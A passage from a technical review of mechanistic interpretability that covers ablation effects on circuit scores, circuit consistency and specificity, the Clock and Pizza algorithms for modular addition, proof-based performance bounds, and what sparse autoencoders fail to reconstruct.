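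On this task, Q is instead the share of prompts on which the circuit picks a later year, regardless of which year the model picks. The jump to 53.4 percent therefore shows that F can rank circuits that are worse at the task above better ones, but it is less direct evidence about how well they match the model. The size of the jump also depends on the scoring formula. With logit difference in place of KL divergence, zero ablation misranks only about 25 percent of the greater-than pairs. On the indirect-object task, the same change raises the rate from 19.5 to about 79 percent, so the lower-scoring circuit in a pair is usually the better one.

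The researchers then compared circuits found by search algorithms, including ACDC, EAP-IG, EAP (a simpler gradient method) and Edge-SP (which trains a mask over the connections). Each method ran 30 times per task, and every circuit was the same size as the published one. F misranked the following shares of pairs of circuits found by the same method on the four pretrained-model tasks.

| Method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
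|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Resampling misranked 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, but most of the resulting losses were small. Each of the 100 test prompts ran with three sets of stand-in values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a single answer changes Q by a third of a point. The median loss in the misranked pairs was 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300, and only 36 of the 959 pairs lost 5 points or more. Many of these pairs are close to ties, and because F and Q use different prompts, chance could account for some of the misrankings. The losses under zero ablation are harder to attribute to near-ties or chance, because 506 of the 2,192 misranked pairs lost at least 5 points.

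A more basic difficulty with Q is that it also comes from a circuit surrounded by stand-ins. When mean or zero ablation ranks circuits differently from Q, both rankings come from altered contexts, so we can call one circuit better only if we trust resampling. Geng and colleagues give some reason to trust it. The known mechanisms in the small models reach a Q of 97 to 100 percent, the published indirect-object circuit reaches 99, and larger edits generally lower Q. But the published circuit for Python documentation reaches only 34 percent, and the circuits from three of the four search methods average slightly higher. Resampling itself may cause the low score, since Zhang and colleagues found that the published circuit for this task kept 77.1 percent of the model's correct answers under mean ablation but only 47.2 percent under resampling. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit could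 also give the same answers as the model without using the same mechanism.

### Restoring signals from the intact model

The ranking in the invented example is easy to fix. If we give circuit B the true value g = 1 and leave the cue at zero, B outputs 3·s. Its distance from y is then always 1, so F(B) rises to −1. F(W) stays at −3 because W doesn't use g, so B now correctly ranks above W.

Geng and colleagues tried the same kind of repair on 100 misranked pairs of circuits. They recorded the intact model's signals on each prompt, then restored those signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and left the stand-ins in place on the rest. They grouped the omitted connections by the component they feed into, and for each pair tried up to 50 random selections of 5 to 80 percent of the groups. They counted a repair only if the same selection also corrected the ranking on separate prompts.

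This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that F had misranked under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the groups was enough, typically the connections into a single component. A few missing inputs can therefore determine which of two circuits scores higher.

The 96 percent doesn't estimate how many misrankings context distortion causes, because the researchers chose pairs with a gap in Q of at least half a point that F misranked on both sets of prompts, and spread them across tasks and methods. They also ran no matched random controls. Since all 100 pairs started out misranked, the experiment can't show how often the same restorations would spoil a correct ranking. Restoring a signal also doesn't yield a better scoring method, because the signal may carry information the circuit fails to compute.

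### Consistency across prompts and specificity to a task

Even a score free of context distortion would not show whether a circuit is *consistent*, meaning that mostly the same parts matter from one prompt to the next, or *specific*, meaning that those parts matter more for this task than for others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured both on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

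For each of 1,000 prompts per task, EAP-IG selected the 10 percent of parts with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected on at least half of the prompts. This circuit covered a median of 88.6 percent of each prompt's own selection when the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, and 3.9 percent when they were single MLP neurons.

Circuits can overlap little even when the model computes its answer the same way each time. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and obtained 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits differed between common and rare tokens, and even between repeated searches within the same frequency range. Yet connections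 found for only one range also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers ran the same tests on small transformers trained to follow two different rules, and the tests detected separate mechanisms.

The 75 circuits consist of connections between heads and MLPs, so the result may not carry over to neurons. It also depended on a strict test that kept only the selected connections. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. The extra connections carried real signals where the strict test used stand-ins, and these real signals hid the differences between circuits.

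For specificity, Li and Subramani set a circuit's parts to zero and measured

specificity gap = (accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is removed) − (average accuracy lost on it when another task's circuit is removed)

For circuits of heads and MLPs, the average gap between the harm from removing a task's own circuit and the harm from removing another task's circuit was 0.7 points. For example, removing the addition circuit hurt addition about as much as removing the circuit for a science quiz did. For neuron circuits, the gap was 29.4 points. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions. Circuits of whole components were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks, while neuron circuits were more specific but less consistent. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits.

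The search method affected the component circuits more than the task did. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56 percent of their combined parts on average, while circuits that EAP-IG and RelP, another attribution method, found for the same task shared only 23 percent.

Much of the overlap between the tasks' circuits comes from MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Removing an MLP that every task needs will hurt performance on each task, but this reveals little about what the MLP computes for any one of them.

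## An MLP treated as a black box in networks that add numbers modulo a prime

Researchers have studied what an MLP computes in networks small enough to run on every possible input. A standard task is modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a prime p. With p = 113, the answer for 50 and 80 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

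In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network has four attention heads, no normalization, and an MLP with 512 neurons that use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It first memorized the training pairs and much later learned to answer nearly all the others, a delay known as grokking. To study the delay, they first had to work out what the trained network does.

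### Numbers as angles

The network represents each number as a point on several circles, like the hours on a clock face. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding 113 to a number adds k full turns, so numbers with the same remainder modulo 113 share the same point. The network mainly uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

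Adding two numbers now means adding two angles. The cosine of the sum follows from the identity

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and a similar identity gives the sine. The logit of each candidate answer c is then a weighted sum, over the five frequencies, of

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next is about 44.6 degrees. After removing full turns, 50 is at 70.1 degrees and 80 is at 328.1 degrees. The identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees, the angle of 17. The right answer, 17, therefore scores 1 at this frequency. But 25 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 44.6 degrees are almost a full turn. Adding the scores from all five frequencies with equal weights separates the two clearly, giving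 17 a total of 5 and 25 a total of about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues found that the output weights use ten directions in the MLP's activations, two for each frequency. The cosine or sine of w(a+b) explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance along these directions. Keeping only these ten directions halved the loss, while removing them made the network worse than uniform guessing. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variance. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent.

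This is good evidence about what the MLP outputs, but it doesn't explain how the MLP computes those outputs from its inputs. A ReLU neuron has no operation for multiplying two inputs, and the researchers fitted the quadratic formulas to activations they had already computed. Some of the multiplication may happen earlier, since two attention heads also approximate quadratic formulas. Nanda and colleagues describe the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) objects that the MLP was still a black box.

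### Two algorithms for the same answers

That step matters because different computations can produce the same kinds of output from the same kinds of input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer. Another had constant attention weights, so its attention block could not multiply the inputs. Both solved the task and arranged numbers on circles. The researchers concluded that the standard network adds angles as described above, which they call the Clock algorithm, while the other uses a different algorithm they call the Pizza.

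The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. Its coordinates are

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the summed angle. The MLP only has to double that angle, and it can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons are enough to produce an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Up to scaling, the logits at one frequency are

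Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two points lie opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps, because numbers opposite each other on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

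An explanation that mentions only the circles and the final cosine fits both algorithms. If researchers assumed from it that the constant-attention network multiplies its inputs as the Clock does, they would have a spurious finding. Zhong and colleagues used three tests to tell the algorithms apart:

- *Distance irrelevance* compares how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b with how much it varies among all pairs. A low value means that the logit depends heavily on the difference, as the Pizza formula predicts. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.
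- *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether small changes to the two input vectors affect a logit in the same way. The average cosine similarity was 99.4 percent for the constant-attention network and 33.4 percent for the standard one.
- *Circle isolation* removes all but one circle from the input. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, with failures concentrated at particular differences. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the remaining logits, and the Clock formula about 75 percent.

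Later work disputes that these are two separate algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained 703 networks of each of four architectures, including the two thought to learn different algorithms. They also examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In each released network, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variance in the inputs to the ReLU for a group of neurons with the same frequency. Plotted in those two dimensions, the inputs formed the disc that midpoints would form, even in the Clock network. Neither distance irrelevance nor gradient symmetricity always separated the two architectures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and describes both kinds of network as approximate versions of the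 Chinese remainder theorem, a method that recovers a number from its remainders.

These results cast doubt on the idea that the standard network does its multiplication before the MLP. The networks do still differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a clear difference in gradient symmetricity between the architectures, and a few neurons in the standard networks receive an extra second-order signal from the attention block. Whether the architectures use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes.

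### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP on every input and established that it doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues wanted to explain the doubling from the weights. They studied a constant-attention network with 512 neurons, again with p = 59.

Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency and affect the logits at that same frequency. Each neuron has an input phase φᵢ, which is the shift of the wave it responds to, and an output phase, which is the shift of the wave it adds to the logits. The output phase is almost exactly 2φᵢ, and the input phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

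Together, these patterns suggest that the MLP performs numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. If we leave aside the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is the same for every neuron with a given frequency, these neurons add the following to the logit of c:

Σᵢ widthᵢ · ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)) · cos(wc + 2φᵢ)

Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its weights determine the width, and the rest of the expression is the height. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact solution:

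∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

The doubled phase makes this work. Cutting off the negative half of a cosine wave creates new waves, including one at twice the original frequency, and the factor with 2φ picks out that one.

For example, suppose a, b and c are all 0 and 12 neurons have phases 30 degrees apart. Seven of the rectangles have height zero. The others have heights of 1, 0.433 (twice) and −0.25 (twice), which add up to 1.366. Multiplying this sum by the width of each rectangle, 30 degrees (0.524 radians), gives 0.715, while the exact value is 0.667. With four main frequencies, the trained network averages over a hundred neurons for each, so its approximation can be much finer.

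Yip and colleagues then bounded the approximation's error without testing every input. They split ReLU(x) into x/2, which is linear and can be handled separately, and |x|/2. For the absolute-value part, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so its height at a distance d from a neuron's phase differs from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. They added up these limits, with an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly doubled, to get one bound that holds for every a, b and c. Computing this bound takes time proportional to the number of neurons.

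Relative to the typical size of the integral, the error bounds ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 across the four frequencies. The true errors, which the researchers found by checking every input, were 0.03 to 0.05. A bound below 1 is still informative about the MLP, but these bounds are about ten to twenty times larger than the true errors. Some rectangles are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no computationally efficient way to calculate by how much.

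The pattern holds better in some networks than in others. In 100 of 151 networks trained from different random seeds, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. Those 100 networks contained 358 groups of neurons with a shared frequency, and in 295 of the groups all the measured errors were below 10 percent. For those 295 groups, the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound.

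Opening up the MLP also revealed something that the Pizza account had missed. The network's logits fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with R² values of 0.98 and 0.86. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, equal to twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

When the two numbers lie opposite each other, the Pizza term vanishes but −cos(w(a−b)) is 1, so the second frequency still supports the right answer. If its relative weight were 0.4, for example, the combined factor in front of cos(w(a+b−c)) would range from 0.4 to 0.71 instead of from 0 to 1.

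Zhong and colleagues had also seen these extra circles, but concluded that they contribute little to the final predictions, because their network reached 99.7 percent accuracy without them. Accuracy was a poor way to detect this contribution, because a correction can change the logits considerably and still change few answers.

Two theoretical papers support the integration account. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows why training would make the output phase ψ twice the input phase φ. While the weights are small, both phases change at a rate proportional to sin(2φ − ψ), so they stop changing once ψ = 2φ. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random input phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. There, each of the two inputs has its own phase and the output phase is their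 sum, which is 2φ when both input phases equal φ.

### Worst-case bounds on unexplained parts

Yip and colleagues built on a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which turns an explanation of a network into a proof about its accuracy. Mean and resample ablation replace an omitted part with a typical value, but a proof has to hold for any value the part could take, so researchers must assume the most harmful one. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*.

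Suppose the explained parts of a network give the right answer a lead of 5 logits. If the unexplained part can reduce that lead by at most 3, the network is certain to answer correctly. If researchers can only show that it reduces the lead by at most 6, they haven't proved that the answer is right, even if the true reduction is 0.1. They can get a tighter bound by checking more cases, which makes the proof longer, or by understanding the unexplained part better.

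To test the idea, Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks are one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92 percent. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to.

They wrote 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that the accuracy is never below that bound. They measured the length of a proof by the number of operations the program performs. They measured how much a strategy leaves unexplained by counting the free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour if the strategy's assumptions are right. The table below gives average results for some of the strategies, with the last two columns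 rounded to powers of two.

| Strategy | Proved accuracy | Operations | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Check only simplified inputs | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Bound components separately | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| The same, without correcting for shared inputs | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the QK part | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

Running all 16.8 million inputs gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. The second strategy relies on an attention head's output being a weighted average. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points.

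Shorter proofs treat the components separately and assume the worst for each. This can combine values that never occur together. For example, one component might add 10 to a logit when the last number is even and subtract 10 when it is odd, while another does the reverse. Their sum is always 0, but the two separate worst cases add up to −20. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the part of one component's effect that depends only on the shared input into the calculation for the other. That raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same amount of computation.

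The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. Several strategies replace the QK matrix with a simple approximation in which attention depends only on the size of each number. The closer a network's real matrix was to this approximation, the higher the guarantee tended to be for proofs of the same length. The trend was clearest for one type of strategy, where closeness to the approximation explained 41 percent of the variation in the guarantee. This makes the guarantee a useful check on an explanation, but a high guarantee does not by itself show that the explanation is right, since running every input gives a perfect result without any explanation.

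The main obstacle was *compounding structureless error*. The QK matrix is a product of four smaller matrices, and a simple approximation of the whole product has only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated the four matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee useless.

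Errors compound when numbers are multiplied. If each of four factors may be 10 percent too large, their product may be 46 percent too large, and with 20 factors it may be almost seven times its true value. In a trained network, most of these errors may look like noise and largely cancel. But researchers can't use the cancellation in a proof unless they can show that it happens, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for it. They suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens instead of worst-case guarantees.

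### How far the proofs have scaled

In small networks, proofs have helped to expose incomplete explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two permutations of five objects. They could not get a useful accuracy guarantee from either of two conflicting explanations that earlier researchers had proposed, but they found structure that both had overlooked and built a third explanation on it. With this explanation they could prove at least 95 percent accuracy, but only for 45 percent of the networks they trained. The proof ran only three times faster than checking every input.

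*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses automated verification software on vision models instead of handwritten proofs. Its algorithms find circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, or when the values outside the circuit are replaced by any in a continuous range. The second guarantee addresses the dependence of circuit scores on a single replacement value, but only within the chosen range.

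For language models, the most ambitious attempt so far is *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026). A crosscoder is a dictionary of features that reconstructs the activations of several layers at once. The paper sets out a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof, so that researchers would not have to write a new one for each model and task. If eₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, the recipe gives

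eₗ ≤ Kₗ · eₗ₋₁ + nₗ

where Kₗ limits how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and nₗ is the new error that arises in the layer. Errors compound here too. If K were 2 in every layer, an early error could grow about a thousandfold over ten layers.

In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the recipe gave useful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. Much of the difficulty comes from features that feed into the same neuron, because ReLU(x + y) generally differs from ReLU(x) + ReLU(y). The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions. They tested the result in the model's second layer by keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron for each token. This preserved 63 percent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder.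 The penalty makes the MLP easier to describe one feature at a time, but the explicit bounds do not yet cover attention or normalization.

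## What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

A dictionary of features describes only the part of an activation that its features rebuild, and the rest goes into an error term. Suppose researchers search a dictionary of thousands of features for one that represents harmful intent and find none. The model may not represent harmful intent in those activations, or the dictionary may have missed the concept or split it among many features that each look like something else. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know something about what the error term contains, and they can learn very little about that from the usual scores for reconstruction quality.

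### Small errors with large effects

The most common score is the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − m‖²)

As before, x̂ is the reconstruction of the activation x, and m is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always equals m scores 0.

This score weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, regardless of what later layers do with it. Suppose activations have a variance of 99 along a direction that later layers don't use, and a variance of 1 along a direction that determines whether the model answers yes or no. The score would favor a dictionary that contains only the first direction, which explains 99 percent of the variance, over one that contains only the second, which explains 1 percent but preserves the model's answer.

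Real models show milder versions of this mismatch. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which the direction with the most variance had no measurable function after the first token position. An ordinary dictionary used 593 features to represent it, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two. In another experiment, researchers split the vectors for various concepts into two components, the smaller of which typically held 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping in the smaller component of a second concept brought that concept into the model's top five outputs on 59 percent of trials, compared with only 5 percent for the larger component.

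A more direct test inserts the reconstruction into the model and measures how much worse the model then predicts text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, use a standard version of this score:

loss recovered = 1 − (L(x̂) − L(x)) / (L(0) − L(x))

The fraction of loss recovered compares the model's prediction loss when an activation is replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction with its loss when the activation is left intact or replaced by zeros. This score can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss so much. If the loss is 2.0 with the true activation, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros, the autoencoder recovers 95 percent of the loss. Yet an increase of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right next token about a third less probability.

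In 2024 Gurnee tested whether errors of the same length change a model's predictions equally. In GPT-2 small, he replaced activations in the residual stream with either their sparse autoencoder reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals. Over two million tokens, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. The reconstructions still had more than twice the effect when he replaced the activation at only one token, so errors that build up across tokens don't fully explain the difference.

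The random points may have been too easy a comparison. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites two follow-up studies that instead moved activations along the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and a random direction may mostly point where real activations vary little and later layers hardly respond. Random errors would then be unusually harmless, and reconstruction errors about as harmful as other realistic changes. Either way, the length of an error is a poor measure of its effect.

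### What the error contains

Engels and colleagues studied the error itself. If a dictionary lacks some features, and those features are directions in the activation, a linear formula should recover part of the error from the activation. They therefore fitted a matrix B so that

ε ≈ Bx

using 150,000 activations, and tested it on another 97,000. They repeated this for hundreds of dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Depending on the dictionary, the formula explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error. A similar formula for the error's squared length typically explained 70 to 95 percent, although it did worse in the first and last few layers.

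Tokens that a small dictionary reconstructs badly are mostly the ones that a larger dictionary reconstructs badly too.

Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. They compared dictionaries of different sizes for a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active features per token. Larger dictionaries had smaller total errors, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant, so nearly all the improvement came from the linear error. They attribute this improvement to features that the larger dictionaries had learned and the smaller ones lacked. When they extrapolated the trend to still larger dictionaries, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error, which implies that some linear error would remain however large the dictionary.

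| Part of the error | Can a linear formula predict it? | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Yes | Shrinks as the dictionary learns them |
| Remaining linear error | Yes | Projected to persist |
| Nonlinear error | No | Roughly constant in middle layers |

The boundary between the first two rows depends on extrapolating to dictionaries larger than any they tested. In some other layers, the nonlinear error did shrink somewhat as the dictionary grew.

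Engels and colleagues trained new, separate sparse autoencoders on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error to test whether the two parts differ. The one for the nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These small differences are consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer unlearned features, but they don't show that it contains none. Both parts also hurt the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so researchers can't dismiss the nonlinear part as noise.

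The nonlinear error was also hard to reduce. A better method for choosing the feature strengths lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Features from the preceding components predicted up to about 10 percent of the total error.

A linear formula can predict the error even when the dictionary is missing no concepts. If a dictionary reconstructed every activation x as 0.9x, the error would be 0.1x, which is perfectly predictable, but no feature would be missing. Engels and colleagues checked for such shrinkage and found that it explains only part of the result. Dense signals are harder to rule out. If some directions vary on every token instead of representing occasional concepts, a dictionary that ignores them leaves an error that is a linear function of x but contains no nameable feature.

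Nonlinear error can also involve features the dictionary already contains. Many sparse autoencoders set a feature to zero when its strength is below a threshold, and the weak signal they discard is a nonlinear function of the activation. Researchers therefore can't use the sizes of the linear and nonlinear parts of the error to infer how many concepts a dictionary lacks.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

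Even a zero error would not show that the features are the right ones. Suppose the activation is always a positive multiple a of a single direction v. The obvious dictionary contains v. But take a direction u at right angles to v and define two features

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

The two features sum to 2 cos θ · v, so giving each a strength of a/(2 cos θ) reconstructs the activation exactly. If θ is 80 degrees, each feature has a cosine similarity of 0.17 with v. A second dictionary could use the same angle with a different perpendicular direction, and its features would have a cosine similarity of 0.03 with those of the first. Neither dictionary contains a feature that resembles v, although both reconstruct the activation without error.

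*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many such dictionaries exist if two or more features can be active at once. A penalty on feature strengths would favour v, because the two-feature version needs larger strengths to produce the same activation.

A dictionary may also contain a feature's direction and still fail to show that the feature is active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two features point in opposite directions along the same dimension. If their strengths are 1.0 and 0.8, the activation along that dimension is 0.2. The autoencoder assigns 0.2 to the first feature and 0 to the second, which reconstructs the activation perfectly but misses the second feature. Later layers receive the same 0.2, so they can't recover the original strengths from this dimension either. Cui and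 colleagues prove that this problem disappears when features are extremely sparse, because two features are then almost never active together.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested feature recovery on artificial activations whose true features were known. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each activation from about 20 of them. Every dictionary matched this setup, with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time. A true feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned feature was above 0.8.

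When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 of the 3,200, while the fourth type, TopK, found 99.9 percent. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for each activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

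TopK lost most of this advantage when some features were much more common than others, as they are in real text. All four types then explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, mostly the most frequent ones.

Reconstructing the remaining variance, almost a third of the total, would not necessarily recover the right features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs that ended with very little reconstruction error. None recovered all 256 true features, and only 0.42 percent of the possible matches to true features occurred across all runs. However, these dictionaries used about ten times as many features at once as the true description required, which makes accurate reconstruction easier.

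Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained dictionaries with partly random ones. In some of the partly random dictionaries, they fixed the feature directions at random values, and in others they fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. In the loosest version, the feature directions could change but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B, the best partly random dictionaries came close to the fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact in the model's output without changing others.

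The loosest control still allows a lot of learning. A feature can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction and still have one of 0.6 with some learned direction, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Dictionaries with fixed directions did worse on several tests. They explained 0.58 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for a trained dictionary, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts. Shi and colleagues report that such a dictionary was also much worse than trained ones at controlling GPT-2 small's answers on the indirect-object task. Like Korznikov and colleagues, we can therefore read the sanity checks as stronger evidence against the common scores than against dictionaries.

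### Reconstruction and the effects of features

Researchers often use several features together to explain or change a model's behaviour, which is easiest if the features' effects add up. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether they do by removing different subsets of the 16 most active features on a prompt and measuring the change in the output. They used some of the subsets to estimate each feature's effect, then added up these effects to predict the change for the remaining subsets.

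In October 2026 they reported that reconstruction quality was barely related to the quality of these predictions. They compared six dictionaries for the same place in Gemma-3 1B on three tasks. The rank correlations between unexplained variance and how often a prediction got the direction of the effect wrong were −0.08, −0.11 and −0.01. They also used the predictions to choose the subset with the highest output score. The correlation between unexplained variance and how far the chosen subset scored below the true best was at most 0.03.

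These figures show that a smaller error does not make the combined effects of features easier to predict. They don't measure the harm of omitting the error term, because Ma and colleagues left it in place in every run.

The same experiments give some support to the learned features. In all 18 combinations of three larger models and six tasks, their effects were closer to additive than those of random rotations of the same features. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, adding the individual effects left about 2 percent of the variation in behaviour unexplained, compared with 12 percent for the rotated features. Both sets of directions span the same space, so measuring variance explained would not reveal this difference.

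### Concepts that dictionaries miss

Training favours common features. A feature that appears on one token in a billion hardly affects the average error, so including it in the dictionary gains almost nothing. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The model could list all the London boroughs, but researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in a dictionary with 34 million features. The dictionary clearly missed information that the model had learned. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, add that the same research found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections.

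Training a dictionary on narrower text reduces how much it misses in that subject. Muhamed and colleagues trained an existing dictionary further on passages related to physics, and its features then covered more of the rare words in physics papers. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries on medical questions, and these explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance on such text than general dictionaries did. But researchers can do this only if they already know which subject the missing concept belongs to.

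Researchers can check whether a model represents a concept that the dictionary seems to lack by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the full activation with labelled examples. Shi and colleagues review an experiment with a transformer trained on chess moves, where the position of every piece is known. Probes detected properties of the board with a score of 0.98, while the best dictionaries reached 0.48 when a single feature had to detect each property. A rule that could combine several features raised the dictionaries' score to 0.85. Even the probes did poorly on 6 of 15 strategic concepts, so the dictionaries may lack good features for those because the model doesn't represent them well.

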